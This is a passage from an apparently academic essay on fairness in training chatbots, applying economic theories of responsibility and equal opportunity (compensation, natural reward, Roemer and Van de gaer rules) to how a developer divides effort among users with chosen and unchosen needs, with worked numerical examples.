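Even this simple version depends on how the developer splits the factor. Cal needs three more units per point than Ann, and the developer could instead attribute half of those three to the taste. Cal would then count as needing 2.5 units per point and get 6.7 of the twelve. Multiplying makes more sense if the taste doubles the work on every answer, whether or not the answer also has to suit a screen reader.

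### Lowering Cal's weight instead

At $p = -1$, a developer could get the same result as rescaling by giving Cal a smaller weight in the power mean. If Cal chose the whole factor of 4, cutting Cal's weight to a quarter of Ann's gives everyone four units. Changing the weight has no effect under maxmin.

The two methods agree there because of a simple identity. Each person contributes $w_i s_i^{\,p}$ to the sum inside the power mean, and rescaling changes this to

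$$w_i (h_i s_i)^p = (w_i h_i^{\,p})\, s_i^{\,p}.$$

Rescaling satisfaction by $h_i$ is therefore the same as multiplying the weight by $h_i^{\,p}$. With $h = 4$, the multiplier is ¼ at $p = -1$, 1 at $p = 0$, and 2 at $p = 0.5$. The table shows how many of the twelve units Cal gets.

| Objective | No filter | Rescale by 2 | Rescale by 4 | Weight of ¼ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maxmin | 8 | 6 | 4 | 8 |
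| $p = -1$ | 6 | 5.0 | 4 | 4 |
| $p = 0$ | 4 | 4 | 4 | 1.3 |
| $p = 0.5$ | 1.3 | 2.4 | 4 | 0.1 |

At $p = 0.5$, rescaling triples Cal's share, because an objective with $p$ between 0 and 1 gives less effort to people who are hard to satisfy, and rescaling makes Cal look easier to satisfy. Rescaling also gets the moral order backwards, since Cal gets 1.3 units if Cal's factor of 4 comes entirely from blindness, but 4 units if it comes entirely from a cultivated taste. So rescaling makes sense as a responsibility filter only when $p$ is negative.

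A smaller weight lowers Cal's share at every finite $p$ in the table, even at $p = 0$, where the taste does not reduce what Ann and Ben get.

These differences matter for objectives that developers already use. *GTAlign* uses $p = 0$, so multiplying the user's welfare by a constant would multiply every score by another constant and leave the ranking of answers unchanged. *When to Ask a Question* (2026), which studies when a generative AI tool should ask the user something before answering, uses a similar family with a parameter $\gamma$. Setting $\gamma = 0$ gives utilitarian welfare, $\gamma = 1$ gives Nash welfare and infinite $\gamma$ gives maxmin. A rescaling filter would have its intended effect there only above $\gamma = 1$.

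An objective with $p = 0$ still needs a responsibility filter, because it holds Cal responsible for blindness as well as for taste. It can be read as already holding people responsible for how much satisfaction they get from their share, and *Compensation and Responsibility* (Fleurbaey and Maniquet 2006) mentions a similar reading of a bargaining rule based on the same product of satisfactions.

### What people with different choices should get

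The formulas so far rest on an unexamined assumption about what should happen to people who made different choices. In their survey, Fleurbaey and Maniquet distinguish three principles a responsibility filter could follow and explain them using an example about income support.

Each person's well-being is $u = (x + y)z$, where $x$ is the amount of a resource the government gives them, $y$ is their social background, which they did not choose, and $z$ is their effort, for which they are responsible. Background and effort each take the value 1 or 3, every combination is equally common, and the government has four units of the resource per person to hand out.

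| | Poor background, low effort | Poor background, high effort | Rich background, low effort | Rich background, high effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy A: resources | 5 | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| Policy A: well-being | 6 | 18 | 6 | 18 |
| Policy B: resources | 2 | 8 | 0 | 6 |
| Policy B: well-being | 3 | 27 | 3 | 27 |

Both policies satisfy the compensation principle, which requires that people who differ only in characteristics they are not responsible for end up equally well off. Under either policy, people who make the same effort are equally well off, whatever their background.

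Policy A also satisfies the natural reward principle, which requires equal resources for people who differ only in characteristics they are responsible for. Everyone from a poor background gets five units, however much effort they make. People who make more effort end up better off, but only because they do more with the same resources.

Policy B follows the utilitarian reward principle instead. Once background makes no difference, it maximises total well-being by giving as much as possible to people who make a high effort, because each unit raises their well-being three times as much as it would for people who make a low effort. Average well-being rises from 12 to 15, and the well-being of people who make a low effort falls by half.

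Both reward principles are presented as indifferent to inequalities that people are responsible for. Under natural reward, this means the government doesn't interfere with those inequalities, whereas under utilitarian reward it ignores how well-being is distributed and may widen them whenever that raises total well-being. *Responsibility* (2009), a handbook chapter, describes this as a deep opposition between a "liberal" and a "utilitarian" conception of responsibility.

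The philosophical arguments for a filter support natural reward much better. According to Fleurbaey and Maniquet, Rawls and Dworkin build their theories around it, and Arneson and Cohen endorse something similar, though they disagree about what people are responsible for. No philosopher in this literature seems to have argued explicitly for giving extra resources to people whose choices make them easier to benefit.

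Utilitarian reward does not always favour people who make a high effort. Fleurbaey and Maniquet change the formula so that each further unit does less good for people who are already well off. Maximising the total then gives more to people who make a low effort, which narrows the gap that policy A would leave. Utilitarian reward therefore does not fix how much people should gain or lose by their choices, because that depends on where the next unit does most good.

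### When compensation and natural reward conflict

Policy A satisfies both compensation and natural reward, but in many situations no policy can. In Fleurbaey and Maniquet's second example, well-being is $u = xz + y$. If we apply this to chatbot users, $y$ is the satisfaction they already get because the untrained model happens to know their language, and $x$ is the effort the developer then spends on them. The variable $z$ is the satisfaction that each unit of effort adds, which depends on tastes they have cultivated. A user with $z = 3$ is easier to please than a user with $z = 1$.

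A user who speaks a poorly served language starts two points behind. Making up those points takes two units of effort if the user is hard to please, but only two thirds of a unit if the user is easy to please. The effort needed to offset the unchosen disadvantage therefore depends on the chosen taste.

| | Poorly served language, hard to please | Poorly served language, easy to please | Well-served language, hard to please | Well-served language, easy to please |
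|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy A1: units | 5 | 4.3 | 3 | 3.7 |
| Policy A1: satisfaction | 6 | 14 | 6 | 14 |
| Policy A2: units | 4.5 | 4.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Policy A2: satisfaction | 5.5 | 14.5 | 6.5 | 13.5 |

Policy A1 fully compensates for language, since people with the same taste are equally satisfied whichever language they speak. But it gives two speakers of the same language different amounts of effort because their tastes differ, which violates natural reward. Policy A2 gives them the same amount, but it compensates too little for language among people who are hard to please and too much among people who are easy to please.

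Economists often test for fairness by asking whether anyone envies anyone else. Here, a person envies another if, by their own taste, they would prefer the other's combination of effort and language. A hard-to-please speaker of the poorly served language envies an easy-to-please speaker of the well-served one unless they get at least two more units of effort. But the easy-to-please speaker envies the hard-to-please one if the gap exceeds two thirds of a unit, so no division leaves both free of envy.

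It is not obvious that compensation should take priority in such conflicts, even though it is the reason for helping anyone. Among speakers of the poorly served language, Policy A1 gives extra effort to those with expensive tastes. If they are responsible for how little each unit of effort does for them, A1 compensates them partly for their own choices.

A third example supports the other side. Suppose that satisfaction is $u = x + yz$, where $y$ is how well the model handles a user's language and $z$ is how much work the user puts into writing clear requests. Both again take the values 1 and 3. A policy that follows natural reward gives six units of help to each speaker of the poorly served language and two to each speaker of the other. Careful requests then raise satisfaction from 7 to 9 for the first group, but from 5 to 11 for the second. The first group can fairly complain that the same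 work raises their satisfaction less because of a language they did not choose, and giving everyone equal help would not change that.

Cal's example avoids the conflict because the taste doubles the effort each point takes whether or not the user is blind, and blindness doubles it whatever the user's taste. The developer can therefore give each blind user twice as many units as each sighted user. Two people with the same taste then end up equally satisfied, and two people with the same eyesight get the same number of units. The division into 3, 3 and 6 also passes the envy test. If Cal had Ann's eyesight and Ann's three units but kept the cultivated taste, Cal's satisfaction would still be 1.5.

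Fleurbaey and Maniquet report an exact result for a simpler setting, in which resources add directly to well-being, so that $u = x + v(y, z)$. A rule can satisfy both principles in every situation of this kind only if $v$ is the sum of a term that depends on $y$ and a term that depends on $z$. A developer would have little reason to expect real preferences to separate in this way. For example, someone who likes ornate prose may barely notice poor image descriptions, or may mind them more than other people do.

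### Conditional equality and egalitarian equivalence

If the factors do not separate, the developer can satisfy one principle fully and the other in part. Economists have developed a family of rules for each choice.

Conditional equality keeps natural reward. The developer picks a reference taste and works out how satisfied each person would be if they had that taste but kept their actual circumstances and units. The rule then makes these hypothetical satisfactions equal, or raises the lowest as high as possible. It selects policy A2 when the reference is $z = 2$, halfway between the two tastes. Under A2, everyone would have a satisfaction of 10 if they had that reference taste.

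Egalitarian equivalence keeps compensation. The developer picks reference circumstances and, using each person's actual taste, calculates how many units would give that person their present satisfaction in those circumstances. The developer then makes that number equal for everyone. A reference of $y = 2$ gives Policy A1, under which each person is as satisfied as they would be with four units and $y = 2$.

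The choice of reference determines who benefits more. Under conditional equality with $z = 1$ as the reference, speakers of the poorly served language get five units each and the others get three. Hard-to-please people then have equal satisfaction across the two languages, but easy-to-please people have satisfaction of 16 in the poorly served language and 12 in the other. Under egalitarian equivalence with $y = 1$ as the reference, every speaker of the poorly served language gets 4.7 units, so natural reward holds within that group. In the other group, hard-to-please people get 2.7 units and easy-to-please people get 4.

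In Cal's example, the reference makes no difference. Conditional equality divides everybody's $x_i / a_i$ by the same reference taste before comparing them, and egalitarian equivalence multiplies them by the same reference circumstance. Both give the rescaling filter and the division into 3, 3 and 6.

Sekiguchi (2009), in *Compensation and Responsibility*, writes conditional equality as an explicit formula for the setting in which resources add directly to well-being. If $\tilde z$ is the reference taste and there are $n$ people, person $i$ receives

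$$x_i = -v(y_i, \tilde z) + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j} v(y_j, \tilde z).$$

The transfer makes up the difference in value between the person's circumstances and the average person's, both measured by the reference standard. It doesn't depend on anyone's actual tastes unless the developer uses them to choose the reference.

Choosing the reference that way is subject to a version of the economist Kenneth Arrow's theorem about voting. Suppose the developer asks users only to rank circumstances, such as being blind, being dyslexic and speaking a poorly served language. Sekiguchi considers rules that meet three conditions. First, if everyone thinks one person's circumstances are worse than another's, the person in the worse circumstances gets more help. Second, which of two circumstances earns more help does not depend on what circumstances other people have. Third, it depends only on how people rank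 those two, not on their views about a third. With at least three circumstances and no restriction on how people may rank them, the only rules that meet all three conditions follow one person's ranking alone.

The developer could avoid this problem by collecting more information. If users can say on a common scale how much worse one circumstance is than another, the developer can average their answers. The average meets all the conditions once the third is changed to take strength of feeling into account. But strength of feeling is as hard to compare between people as star ratings are.

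### Tastes that turn out badly

Conditional equality and egalitarian equivalence also differ over people who took a risk. In *Egalitarianism, option luck and insurance markets*, Fleurbaey (2007) argues that nobody is ever responsible for being unlucky, even after a deliberate gamble. People may control whether they gamble but not whether they lose, and hardly anyone prefers to lose. One of the two rules still brings back much of Dworkin's option luck, which this argument seems to exclude.

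In his example, 40% of people inherit 100 and the rest inherit nothing, so equal sharing gives everyone 40. Half the people are cautious and keep the money. The other half invest it, and three quarters of the investors double their money while a quarter lose everything. Conditional equality, with the cautious attitude as its reference, makes no further transfers, because every investor could have kept 40. Lucky investors therefore have 80 and unlucky ones have nothing. Egalitarian equivalence, with average luck as its reference, shares the gains and losses among the investors, so each has 60.

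The same choice between rules arises if Cal has learned to enjoy a style that a new version of the chatbot rarely produces, while other users took the same risk with other styles and were lucky. Conditional equality with a cautious reference would leave Cal with the loss. Egalitarian equivalence would pool the risk among everyone who cultivated a style, so Cal would bear the average loss from cultivating one but not the loss from having picked the wrong one. That fits the intuition about the woman who came to love driving just before petrol became expensive, but only if enough people made similar choices to share the loss.

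### Roemer and Van de gaer

The rules so far require knowing how each person's satisfaction would change if their tastes or circumstances were different. John Roemer proposed a method that requires only people's actual satisfaction and some measure of how they exercised their responsibility.

Roemer first sorts people into types, which are groups who share the same unchosen circumstances. Within each type, he ranks people by effort, which here covers everything they are responsible for. As in the earlier hiring example, he compares people by their rank within their type, not by how much they did in absolute terms. *A Moral Framework for Understanding of Fair ML through Economic Models* quotes his reason, which is that the spread of effort within a type is a characteristic of the type and not of any individual in it. If blind users write shorter requests because typing takes them longer, no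 individual blind user should be blamed for that.

The last step compares people at the same rank. Let $u_t(\pi)$ be the satisfaction of people of type $t$ at rank $\pi$, which runs from 0 to 1. Roemer takes the lowest satisfaction of any type at each rank and averages these minimums over all the ranks:

$$W_{\text{Roemer}} = \int_0^1 \min_t u_t(\pi)\, d\pi.$$

The economist Dirk Van de gaer reverses the order. He averages over the ranks within each type and then takes the type with the lowest average:

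$$W_{\text{Van de gaer}} = \min_t \int_0^1 u_t(\pi)\, d\pi.$$

Suppose there are two types and two ranks.

| | Low rank | High rank | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type 1 | 2 | 6 | 4 |
| Type 2 | 4 | 5 | 4.5 |
| Lower of the two | 2 | 5 | |

Roemer's score is the average of 2 and 5, which is 3.5. Van de gaer's is the lower of 4 and 4.5, which is 4. The scores also respond to different improvements. Raising type 2's 5 to 6 would lift Roemer's score to 4 and leave Van de gaer's unchanged, because type 2 already has the better average. Raising type 1's 6 to 7 would lift Van de gaer's score to 4.5 but leave Roemer's at 3.5.

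Fleurbaey and Maniquet give an example of a problem with each rule. In the first, type 1 has satisfactions of 2 and 30, and type 2 has 20 and 26. A change that lowers type 1 to 1 and 29 and raises type 2 to 25 and 29 increases Roemer's score from 14 to 15, although it harms everyone in the worse-off type. Van de gaer's rule rejects that change. But it gives the same score to a world in which both types have 2 at the low rank and 30 at the high rank, and a world in which one type has 2 and 30 and the other has 30 and 2. In the second world, people who make the same effort have very different results because of their type, and a responsibility filter should take that into account. Roemer's rule does, scoring the first world 16 and the second 2.

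Both rules can also favor a higher total over compensation. In the income-support example, policy B gives two units to people with a poor background who make a low effort. Moving those units to people who make a high effort raises the score under both rules from 15 to 15.5. Among people who make a low effort, well-being is then 1 for those with a poor background and 3 for those with a rich one.

### Van de gaer's rule in machine learning

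*A Moral Framework for Understanding of Fair ML through Economic Models* turns the idea into a training objective for models that make predictions about people. It begins with Roemer's ranks, but the objective it adopts averages over them within each group before looking for the worst-off group, as Van de gaer's rule does. The developer chooses the model that gives the worst-off group the highest average benefit, on condition that the model's prediction error stays below a limit $\epsilon$:

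$$\max_h \; \min_t \; \frac{1}{n_t}\sum_{i \in t} u_i(h) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \text{error}(h) \le \epsilon.$$

Here $n_t$ is the number of people in group $t$, and $u_i(h)$ is the benefit that person $i$ gets from model $h$. Since the objective compares only group averages, nobody has to measure an individual's effort. The paper's stated reason for using this version is computational simplicity.

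The paper tested the method on data about 1,994 American communities, with a model that predicted violent crime. It compared neighbourhoods with a white majority to those without one, using benefit formulas invented for illustration. Allowing more prediction error raised the worst-off group's average benefit, but it also widened the differences between the groups in how far the model overestimated or underestimated crime. A rival method that kept those differences close to zero left the worst-off group much worse off. Different benefit formulas could have changed the size of that gap, so the result mainly shows that groups can have equal errors without having equal benefits.

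The MaxMin-RLHF system of Chakraborty and colleagues is close to Van de gaer's rule because, apart from the penalty for drift, it maximises the average reward of the worst-off group. But it groups people by which reward model best predicts their choices, so people with an expensive taste can form their own group and get priority as the worst-off one. Grouping people by unchosen circumstances instead would be an easy way for the developer to build a kind of responsibility filter, because the same algorithm would then average Cal's cultivated taste with the preferences of everyone else in Cal's type.

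It would also be harsh. If all of Cal's extra need is chosen, Ann, Ben and Cal belong to one type, and both Roemer's rule and Van de gaer's maximise the average. Ann and Ben get all twelve units and Cal gets nothing. A maxmin objective with a complete rescaling filter would give Cal four units.

For example, four users share twelve units of effort. Two are sighted and two are blind, and in each pair one has a plain taste and the other a cultivated one. Blindness and cultivated taste each double the effort needed per point. The sighted user with plain taste therefore needs one unit per point, the sighted user with cultivated taste and the blind user with plain taste each need two, and the blind user with cultivated taste needs four.

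| Rule | Units to sighted plain, sighted cultivated, blind plain, blind cultivated | Satisfaction, in the same order |
|---|---|---|
| Maxmin without a filter | 1.3, 2.7, 2.7, 5.3 | 1.3, 1.3, 1.3, 1.3 |
| Maxmin with the rescaling filter | 2, 2, 4, 4 | 2, 1, 2, 1 |
| Roemer or Van de gaer | 4, 0, 8, 0 | 4, 0, 4, 0 |

The last two rows both compensate fully for blindness but differ in what they give the people with cultivated tastes. The arguments against subsidising an expensive taste support only the middle row, since they are not reasons to take away anyone's ordinary share.

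A developer cannot tell from satisfaction scores alone whether a policy follows natural reward. Fleurbaey and Maniquet show this by changing the formula in the income-support example to $u = (x + y)z^2/2$. Policy B's well-being figures now come from giving people with the same background equal resources. Policy A's figures now require giving people with a poor background 11 units for low effort and 3 for high effort. An objective based only on the well-being figures would have to rank the policies the same way under both formulas. To apply natural reward, the objective also needs a record of how much effort the developer spends on each person.

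### One parameter for unequal opportunity

Roemer's and Van de gaer's rules give absolute priority to the type that is worst off. Wienand, Magdalou and colleagues (2026), in *Opportunity-Sensitive Social Welfare*, derive a formula that lets the priority vary. They write it for incomes. Let $q_t$ be the share of the population that belongs to type $t$, and let $U_t$ be the average utility of people in that type. Social welfare is

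$$V_\theta = -\frac{1}{\theta} \ln \sum_t q_t\, e^{-\theta U_t}.$$

The parameter $\theta$ measures how much unequal opportunity matters. As $\theta$ approaches 0, the formula becomes the ordinary average of everyone's utility. As it grows without limit, only the worst-off type counts, and if utility is income, the result is Van de gaer's rule.

Between these extremes, a small gain in type $t$'s average utility counts in proportion to $q_t e^{-\theta U_t}$. In one of the paper's examples, 20% of people have rich parents and 80% have poor parents. Everyone earns one or two dollars, and 90% of people with rich parents earn two, compared with 40% of people with poor parents. If utility is the logarithm of income, people with poor parents have 80% of the weight when $\theta$ is 0, 85% when it is 1 and 96% when it is 5.

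The logarithm is more than a convenience. Wienand and colleagues show that if more income is always better, if multiplying all incomes by the same factor never changes a ranking, and if unequal opportunity matters at all, then utility has to be logarithmic. The formula then has a close connection to the power mean. The average logarithm of income within a type is the logarithm of that type's geometric mean, $G_t$, so

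$$V_\theta = \ln \Big(\sum_t q_t\, G_t^{-\theta}\Big)^{-1/\theta}.$$

This is the logarithm of a power mean over types, with $p = -\theta$. In effect, the formula uses $p = 0$ to compare people of the same type and a negative $p$ to compare types. A developer could replace income with satisfaction to get a filter that treats chosen and unchosen disadvantages differently without estimating anyone's chosen factor.

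For the four users, the effect is close to that of the rescaling filter. Since $p = 0$ within a type, the two sighted users always get equal units, as do the two blind users. When $\theta$ is close to 0, everyone gets three units. At $\theta = 1$, each sighted user gets 2.5 and each blind user 3.5. As $\theta$ grows, the shares approach 2, 2, 4 and 4, the same as under maxmin with the filter. Cal would keep an ordinary share however hard the taste became to satisfy, which the rules that take plain averages within a type do not guarantee.

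The choice of $\theta$ is still a value judgement, and it can change the conclusion. In the United States, Wienand and colleagues find that a 10% difference in parental income went with a difference in the child's income of about 3.8% for people born in the 1960s and 2.6% for people born in the 1950s. Average utility was almost the same for both groups. Welfare is therefore much lower for the later group if only the worst-off type counts, but not if $\theta$ is low. The paper finds few comparisons between generations or regions that hold for every reasonable value of $\theta$.

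Grouping people by type also assumes that any difference between the averages of two types is unchosen. Suppose both blind users have cultivated tastes and neither sighted user does. The blind users need four units per point, and the sighted users need one. At very high $\theta$, each blind user gets 4.8 units and each sighted user 1.2, the same as under maxmin with no filter. Roemer would defend this result, because a taste that is common among blind people and rare among others probably has something to do with being blind. A developer who thinks the two blind users simply made the same choice would want to discount the taste, and would have to judge them as individuals to do so.

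## Whether a system could tell chosen from unchosen dissatisfaction

To apply the rescaling filter, developers need to know how much of Cal's extra need is chosen, and to apply the rules based on types, they need a list of everyone's unchosen circumstances. Developers who train on human feedback usually have neither, only a record of which answers people preferred. Collecting more preferences wouldn't give them the missing information.

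### Two histories behind the same answers

Two hypothetical versions of Cal have identical tastes. One learned to love ornate prose from a parent who read aloud every evening. The other deliberately developed the taste as an adult, knowing that the chatbot mostly writes plainly. Both now give an ornate answer a reward two points higher than a plain one.

Under the Bradley–Terry model, the probability that someone prefers one answer to another depends only on the difference between their rewards. With a difference of two points, each Cal picks the ornate answer about 88% of the time. After a thousand such comparisons, the developer will have about 880 ornate choices from either Cal.

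The same holds for any set of comparisons. Let $r$ be a person's reward function and $h$ the history behind it. In comparison $k$, the person picks answer $y_k^+$ over answer $y_k^-$. The probability of the whole record $D$ is

$$P(D \mid r, h) = \prod_k \sigma\big(r(x_k, y_k^+) - r(x_k, y_k^-)\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}.$$

The history $h$ does not appear on the right-hand side, so any test the developer runs on the record will flag both versions of Cal equally often. If the test correctly flags 80% of people who chose their taste, it also flags 80% of people with the same rewards who didn't, and so is right about only 20% of the second group. The two success rates always add up to 100%, so the test does no better than flagging people at random.

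One way around this is to guess people's histories from their preferences, if the two are correlated in the population. If most people who love ornate prose cultivated the taste, the developer could guess that Cal did too. But the developer would first have to learn some of those people's histories from another source, and the guess would apply to everyone with those preferences, including the Cal who picked up the taste in childhood.

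People don't follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) analysed 15,001 votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two language models. Under Bradley–Terry, leads must add up. If one chatbot leads a second by one point and the second leads a third by two, the first must lead the third by three. The votes departed from this rule by more than chance would explain, so no single reward function fits them exactly. The part that no reward function could fit made up 4.2% of the variation between pairs of chatbots, compared with about 2.5% expected from chance.

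These departures don't make the filter work, because the argument holds for any model in which the past affects people's answers only through their current preferences. A developer would need some other trace of the past, such as a tendency to answer faster when a taste is self-taught, and evidence that the trace is reliable.

Comparisons also don't show who is dissatisfied. Adding five points to all of Cal's rewards leaves the differences between them unchanged, so Cal would make the same choices. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) therefore advises against reading a reward model's raw score as an absolute measure of utility. *ResponseRank* (2025) uses additional data to estimate how strong each preference is, but this still doesn't determine the overall level of a person's rewards. A maxmin system that compares rewards between groups therefore depends on some convention for setting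 the zero point. To find out that Cal is at 1 while Ann is at 4, the developer needs another kind of measurement, such as ratings or tests of whether people can use the answers.

### Weak preferences and careless answers

A person who picks one answer 60% of the time might have a slight preference for it, or a strong preference and little attention to spare. Xing models both possibilities with the formula

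$$\ln \frac{P(y_1 \succ y_2)}{P(y_2 \succ y_1)} = \eta + \beta \Delta.$$

Here $\Delta$ is the difference in reward that the person would recognise after careful thought, $\beta$ is how closely they attend to it, and $\eta$ is a default tendency, such as a habit of picking the longer answer. A 60% choice rate makes the left-hand side about 0.4. If $\eta = 0$, that fits $\Delta = 0.4$ with $\beta = 1$, or $\Delta = 4$ with $\beta = 0.1$. It also fits $\beta = 0$ with $\eta = 0.4$. Xing proves that for any assumed rewards and levels of attention, some set of defaults reproduces the observed choices exactly, so more comparisons of the same kind cannot separate reward, attention and default.

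More data can help with the narrower question of which answer people prefer. If the developer already knows how attentive people are and that they have no default tendency, it can work out their preference from enough comparisons. But the less attentive people are, the more comparisons it needs. In Xing's bound, being right 95% of the time about a difference of 0.4 takes at least 21 comparisons at full attention and more than 2,000 at a tenth of full attention.

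This matters for the people a filter is supposed to protect. A blind user comparing two descriptions of a chart can't look at the chart to see which is accurate. The user's choices may split evenly even though the difference is important, and the developer might conclude that the user hardly cares.

*The Sign Estimator* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2025) shows that the standard fitting method adds its own distortion. Under simplifying assumptions, it gives more weight to people whose choices are uncertain than to people whose choices are decisive. In the paper's example, 70% of users slightly prefer one option and 30% strongly prefer the other, and the fitted reward favours the first option however strong the minority's preference is. Ordinary RLHF can therefore already discount intense dissatisfaction, regardless of its source.

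### Watching preferences change

Years of logs could show a developer more than a single round of comparisons. If Eli rated plain prose highly until last spring and has disliked it ever since, he probably acquired the dislike, but the logs might not show why.

In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2026) tested how much repeated choices reveal about why people change their minds. They asked people which of two hypothetical patients should get the only available kidney, and described each patient by eight features, including the number of dependent children and the years spent waiting. Participants could complete up to five sessions of 60 comparisons each within about two weeks. Six comparisons came up twice in every session, with the features reordered each time so that people would be less likely to remember them.

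Of the 1,410 participants, 404 passed the attention checks and completed at least three sessions. On average, these 404 changed their answers to the repeated comparisons 6% to 20% of the time. They changed their answers least often when almost every feature favoured the same patient, and more often when some features favoured each patient.

Keswani and colleagues also fitted a statistical model to each person's choices in each session. They sorted people by how consistently they answered the repeated questions and how similar their models were from one session to the next. The 147 people who were stable on both measures relied on fewer features as the sessions went on. That could mean they were getting tired and taking shortcuts, or that they had worked out what they cared about. A developer would want to ignore the change in the first case and follow it in the second, but the choices look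 the same in both.

The 153 people who were unstable on both measures kept changing how much importance they gave to different features. A model trained on a person's own choices had an error rate 16 percentage points higher for this group than for the stable one. In three of four tests, its predictions for the unstable group also got worse as more time passed after training.

The study concludes that it is hard to identify why a person's preferences changed, even with choices collected over time, because the data do not include people's reasons. It tracked moral judgements about strangers over days, not tastes in writing over years. Longer logs might show larger and clearer changes, though none covers Cal's childhood. The cause of a clear change could still be hard to identify. If Eli started disliking plain prose last spring, he might have trained himself to, or an illness might have made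 it hard for him to enjoy what he used to.

The developer could ask people whether they chose their dissatisfaction, but their answers may be unreliable. Keswani and colleagues asked people who finished all five sessions to rate the importance of each feature and describe their strategy, and found differences between these reports and what their choices implied. People can therefore be wrong about their own preferences even without a reason to lie, and a filter would give them a reason. Self-reports are better evidence for a filter based on endorsement, because Cal is in a good position to say whether the taste is welcome now, but would find it much harder to say whether it was avoidable ten years ago.

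### What "could have avoided it" means

Suppose the developer knows Cal's whole history, including that the taste began with a poetry club at university. To decide whether Cal could have avoided acquiring it, the developer has to consider a life in which Cal didn't join the club, and nobody can observe that life.

*The Fairness Field Guide* (Carey and Wu, 2022) describes two standard frameworks for questions about causes. One is the structural causal model, which uses an equation for each variable to calculate its value from its causes and outside factors. To apply such a model to Cal, the developer would work out the outside factors from what actually happened, change "joined the club" to "did not join" and recalculate Cal's taste. The result would be only as accurate as the equations, and nobody has reliable equations for how people come to love ornate prose.

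The potential outcomes framework compares what happens to people with and without some treatment, which doesn't require a full account of causes. An experiment can estimate the average difference. Suppose a developer offers a random half of users a short course in appreciating plain prose. Afterwards, 40% of the people offered the course like plain prose, compared with 10% of the others. This implies that between 30% and 40% of users would like plain prose if offered the course but not otherwise. The experiment can't identify these users, so it can't show whether Cal, who was never offered the course, is one of them.

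A correct prediction that Cal would have kept plainer tastes without the club does not establish that Cal could reasonably have stayed away. Cohen distinguishes between difficult and costly actions. Giving someone £500 is costly for him but not difficult, while taking a passenger to Heathrow on the back of his bicycle would be very difficult but not costly, because he likes that kind of challenge. Staying away from the club might have been easy for Cal but costly, if it meant losing every friend. A filter needs a standard for how much difficulty or cost excuses a person, and data on causes does not provide one.

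### What Roemer's method assumes

With Roemer's method of comparing people's ranks within their type, a researcher doesn't need to determine what any individual could have done. The researcher only has to decide which circumstances matter (Roemer 2023, *Epistemological Issues in the Theory of Equality of Opportunity*).

Arif Khan, Manis and Stoyanovich (2021) illustrate the appeal of Roemer's approach in *Fairness as Equality of Opportunity*. A child in a circus family has a talent for acrobatics and practises hard. The family notices and teaches the child more, and the child responds by practising harder. The child's skill comes from both luck and effort, and no one can say how much comes from each. Roemer doesn't have to separate the two, because he compares the child only with people in similar circumstances.

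The method replaces that problem with two assumptions. One is that people at the same rank in different types have exercised responsibility to the same degree. David Jenkins objects that this treats effort as comparable between people whose circumstances are radically unequal. Someone who left school at twelve and writes clearer requests than most others who did may have done something quite different from what a graduate does to write clearer requests than most graduates.

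The other assumption is that the list of circumstances is complete, since anything missing from it counts as choice. For example, four sighted users with ordinary tastes share twelve units of effort. Two of them grew up speaking a poorly served language and need two units per point, while the other two need one.

| What the developer records | Units to the two well-served speakers, then the two poorly served | Satisfaction, in the same order |
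|---|---|---|
| Eyesight and language | 2, 2, 4, 4 | 2, 2, 2, 2 |
| Eyesight only | 3, 3, 3, 3 | 3, 3, 1.5, 1.5 |

Both rows use maxmin with the rescaling filter. In the second row, all four users belong to the same type, so the filter treats the extra need of the poorly served speakers as chosen. These speakers lose half a point because the developer did not record their language.

The obvious remedy is to record more circumstances. In lecture slides on measuring inequality of opportunity, the economist Alain Trannoy lists genetic variables among those that researchers lack, and accepts that estimates made without the missing variables will have no causal interpretation. He thinks this is a worry for economic policy, but not for someone who only wants to measure how unequal opportunities are. A filter is more like a policy than a measurement, because it changes what people get.

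Recording every circumstance would not work either. Twenty yes-or-no circumstances produce more than a million possible types, many of which would contain one person or nobody. Someone alone in a type can't be compared with anyone, so the method would attribute all of their dissatisfaction to circumstances. The developer has to stop adding circumstances somewhere, and where they stop determines how much dissatisfaction counts as chosen.

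### Offering an easier alternative

It is easier to test whether Cal could change now. A developer could offer Cal a setting that rewrites plain answers in a more ornate style, much as Cohen's music lover is offered free therapy. The result may not be perfect, but it takes much less work.

Suppose building the setting uses one of the twelve units and reduces Cal's need from four units per point of satisfaction to two. If Cal accepts, a maxmin objective gives Ann and Ben 2.75 units each and Cal the remaining 5.5. Everyone's satisfaction rises from 2 to 2.75, and nobody has had to decide whether Cal was responsible for the original taste.

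A refusal is harder to interpret because Cal might be stubborn, have found the rewritten answers worse than the developer expected, or think that accepting would betray a serious judgement about good writing. Cohen would not automatically treat a refusal as a reason to discount Cal's dissatisfaction, given what he says about Berg lovers. An offer today also doesn't show whether Cal could have avoided developing the taste.

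The developer has better evidence about choices people make inside the product. Suppose the chatbot offers an experimental ornate style, warns that answers in it will often be poor, and records that Cal read the warning before switching the style on. Cal's later complaints about those answers come from a risk Cal could have declined. The developer also knows how much relevant information Cal had, which matters on Cohen's view. A filter limited to such cases would not cover most of the tastes philosophers argue about, but the developer could apply it without guessing about anyone's childhood.

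### Grumpy people and contented people

Some cases might remain unclear even if the developer knew everything about a person's life. Cohen says there is a "vast range" of cases between people who are plainly at fault for their low welfare and people who are plainly unlucky. He gives the example of grumpy people, who need extra resources to become even a little cheerful. It is often very hard to say whether to blame or pity them for their grumpiness.

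A grumpy user might rate every answer two stars lower than other people do. Because the shift is uniform, it would not show up in comparisons between answers, and in star ratings it would look the same as high standards or bad service. Even if the developer learned that the user had been gloomy since childhood, had let it become a habit, and had once turned down help, reasonable people could still disagree about how far the user is responsible.

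To train a classifier, a developer would need example complaints that people had already labelled as chosen or unchosen. For grumpy users, those labels would reflect the labellers' views about whether the users were to blame for their dissatisfaction. A classifier that matched the labels 80% of the time would not necessarily be right about responsibility that often.

The opposite error is to give too little to people who don't complain. Cohen cites Amartya Sen's point that a contented disabled person who needs an expensive prosthesis still has a claim to it, because the claim rests on what the person is unable to do. Suppose Cal is blind and needs four units per point, but has grown used to poor service and gives ratings twice as high as someone with ordinary expectations would. The objective then treats Cal as needing only two units per point, and gives Cal six units and Ann and Ben three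 each. Everyone appears to have a satisfaction of 3, but by ordinary expectations Cal has 1.5, which is less than the 2 that maxmin would provide if Cal's ratings reflected the actual service.

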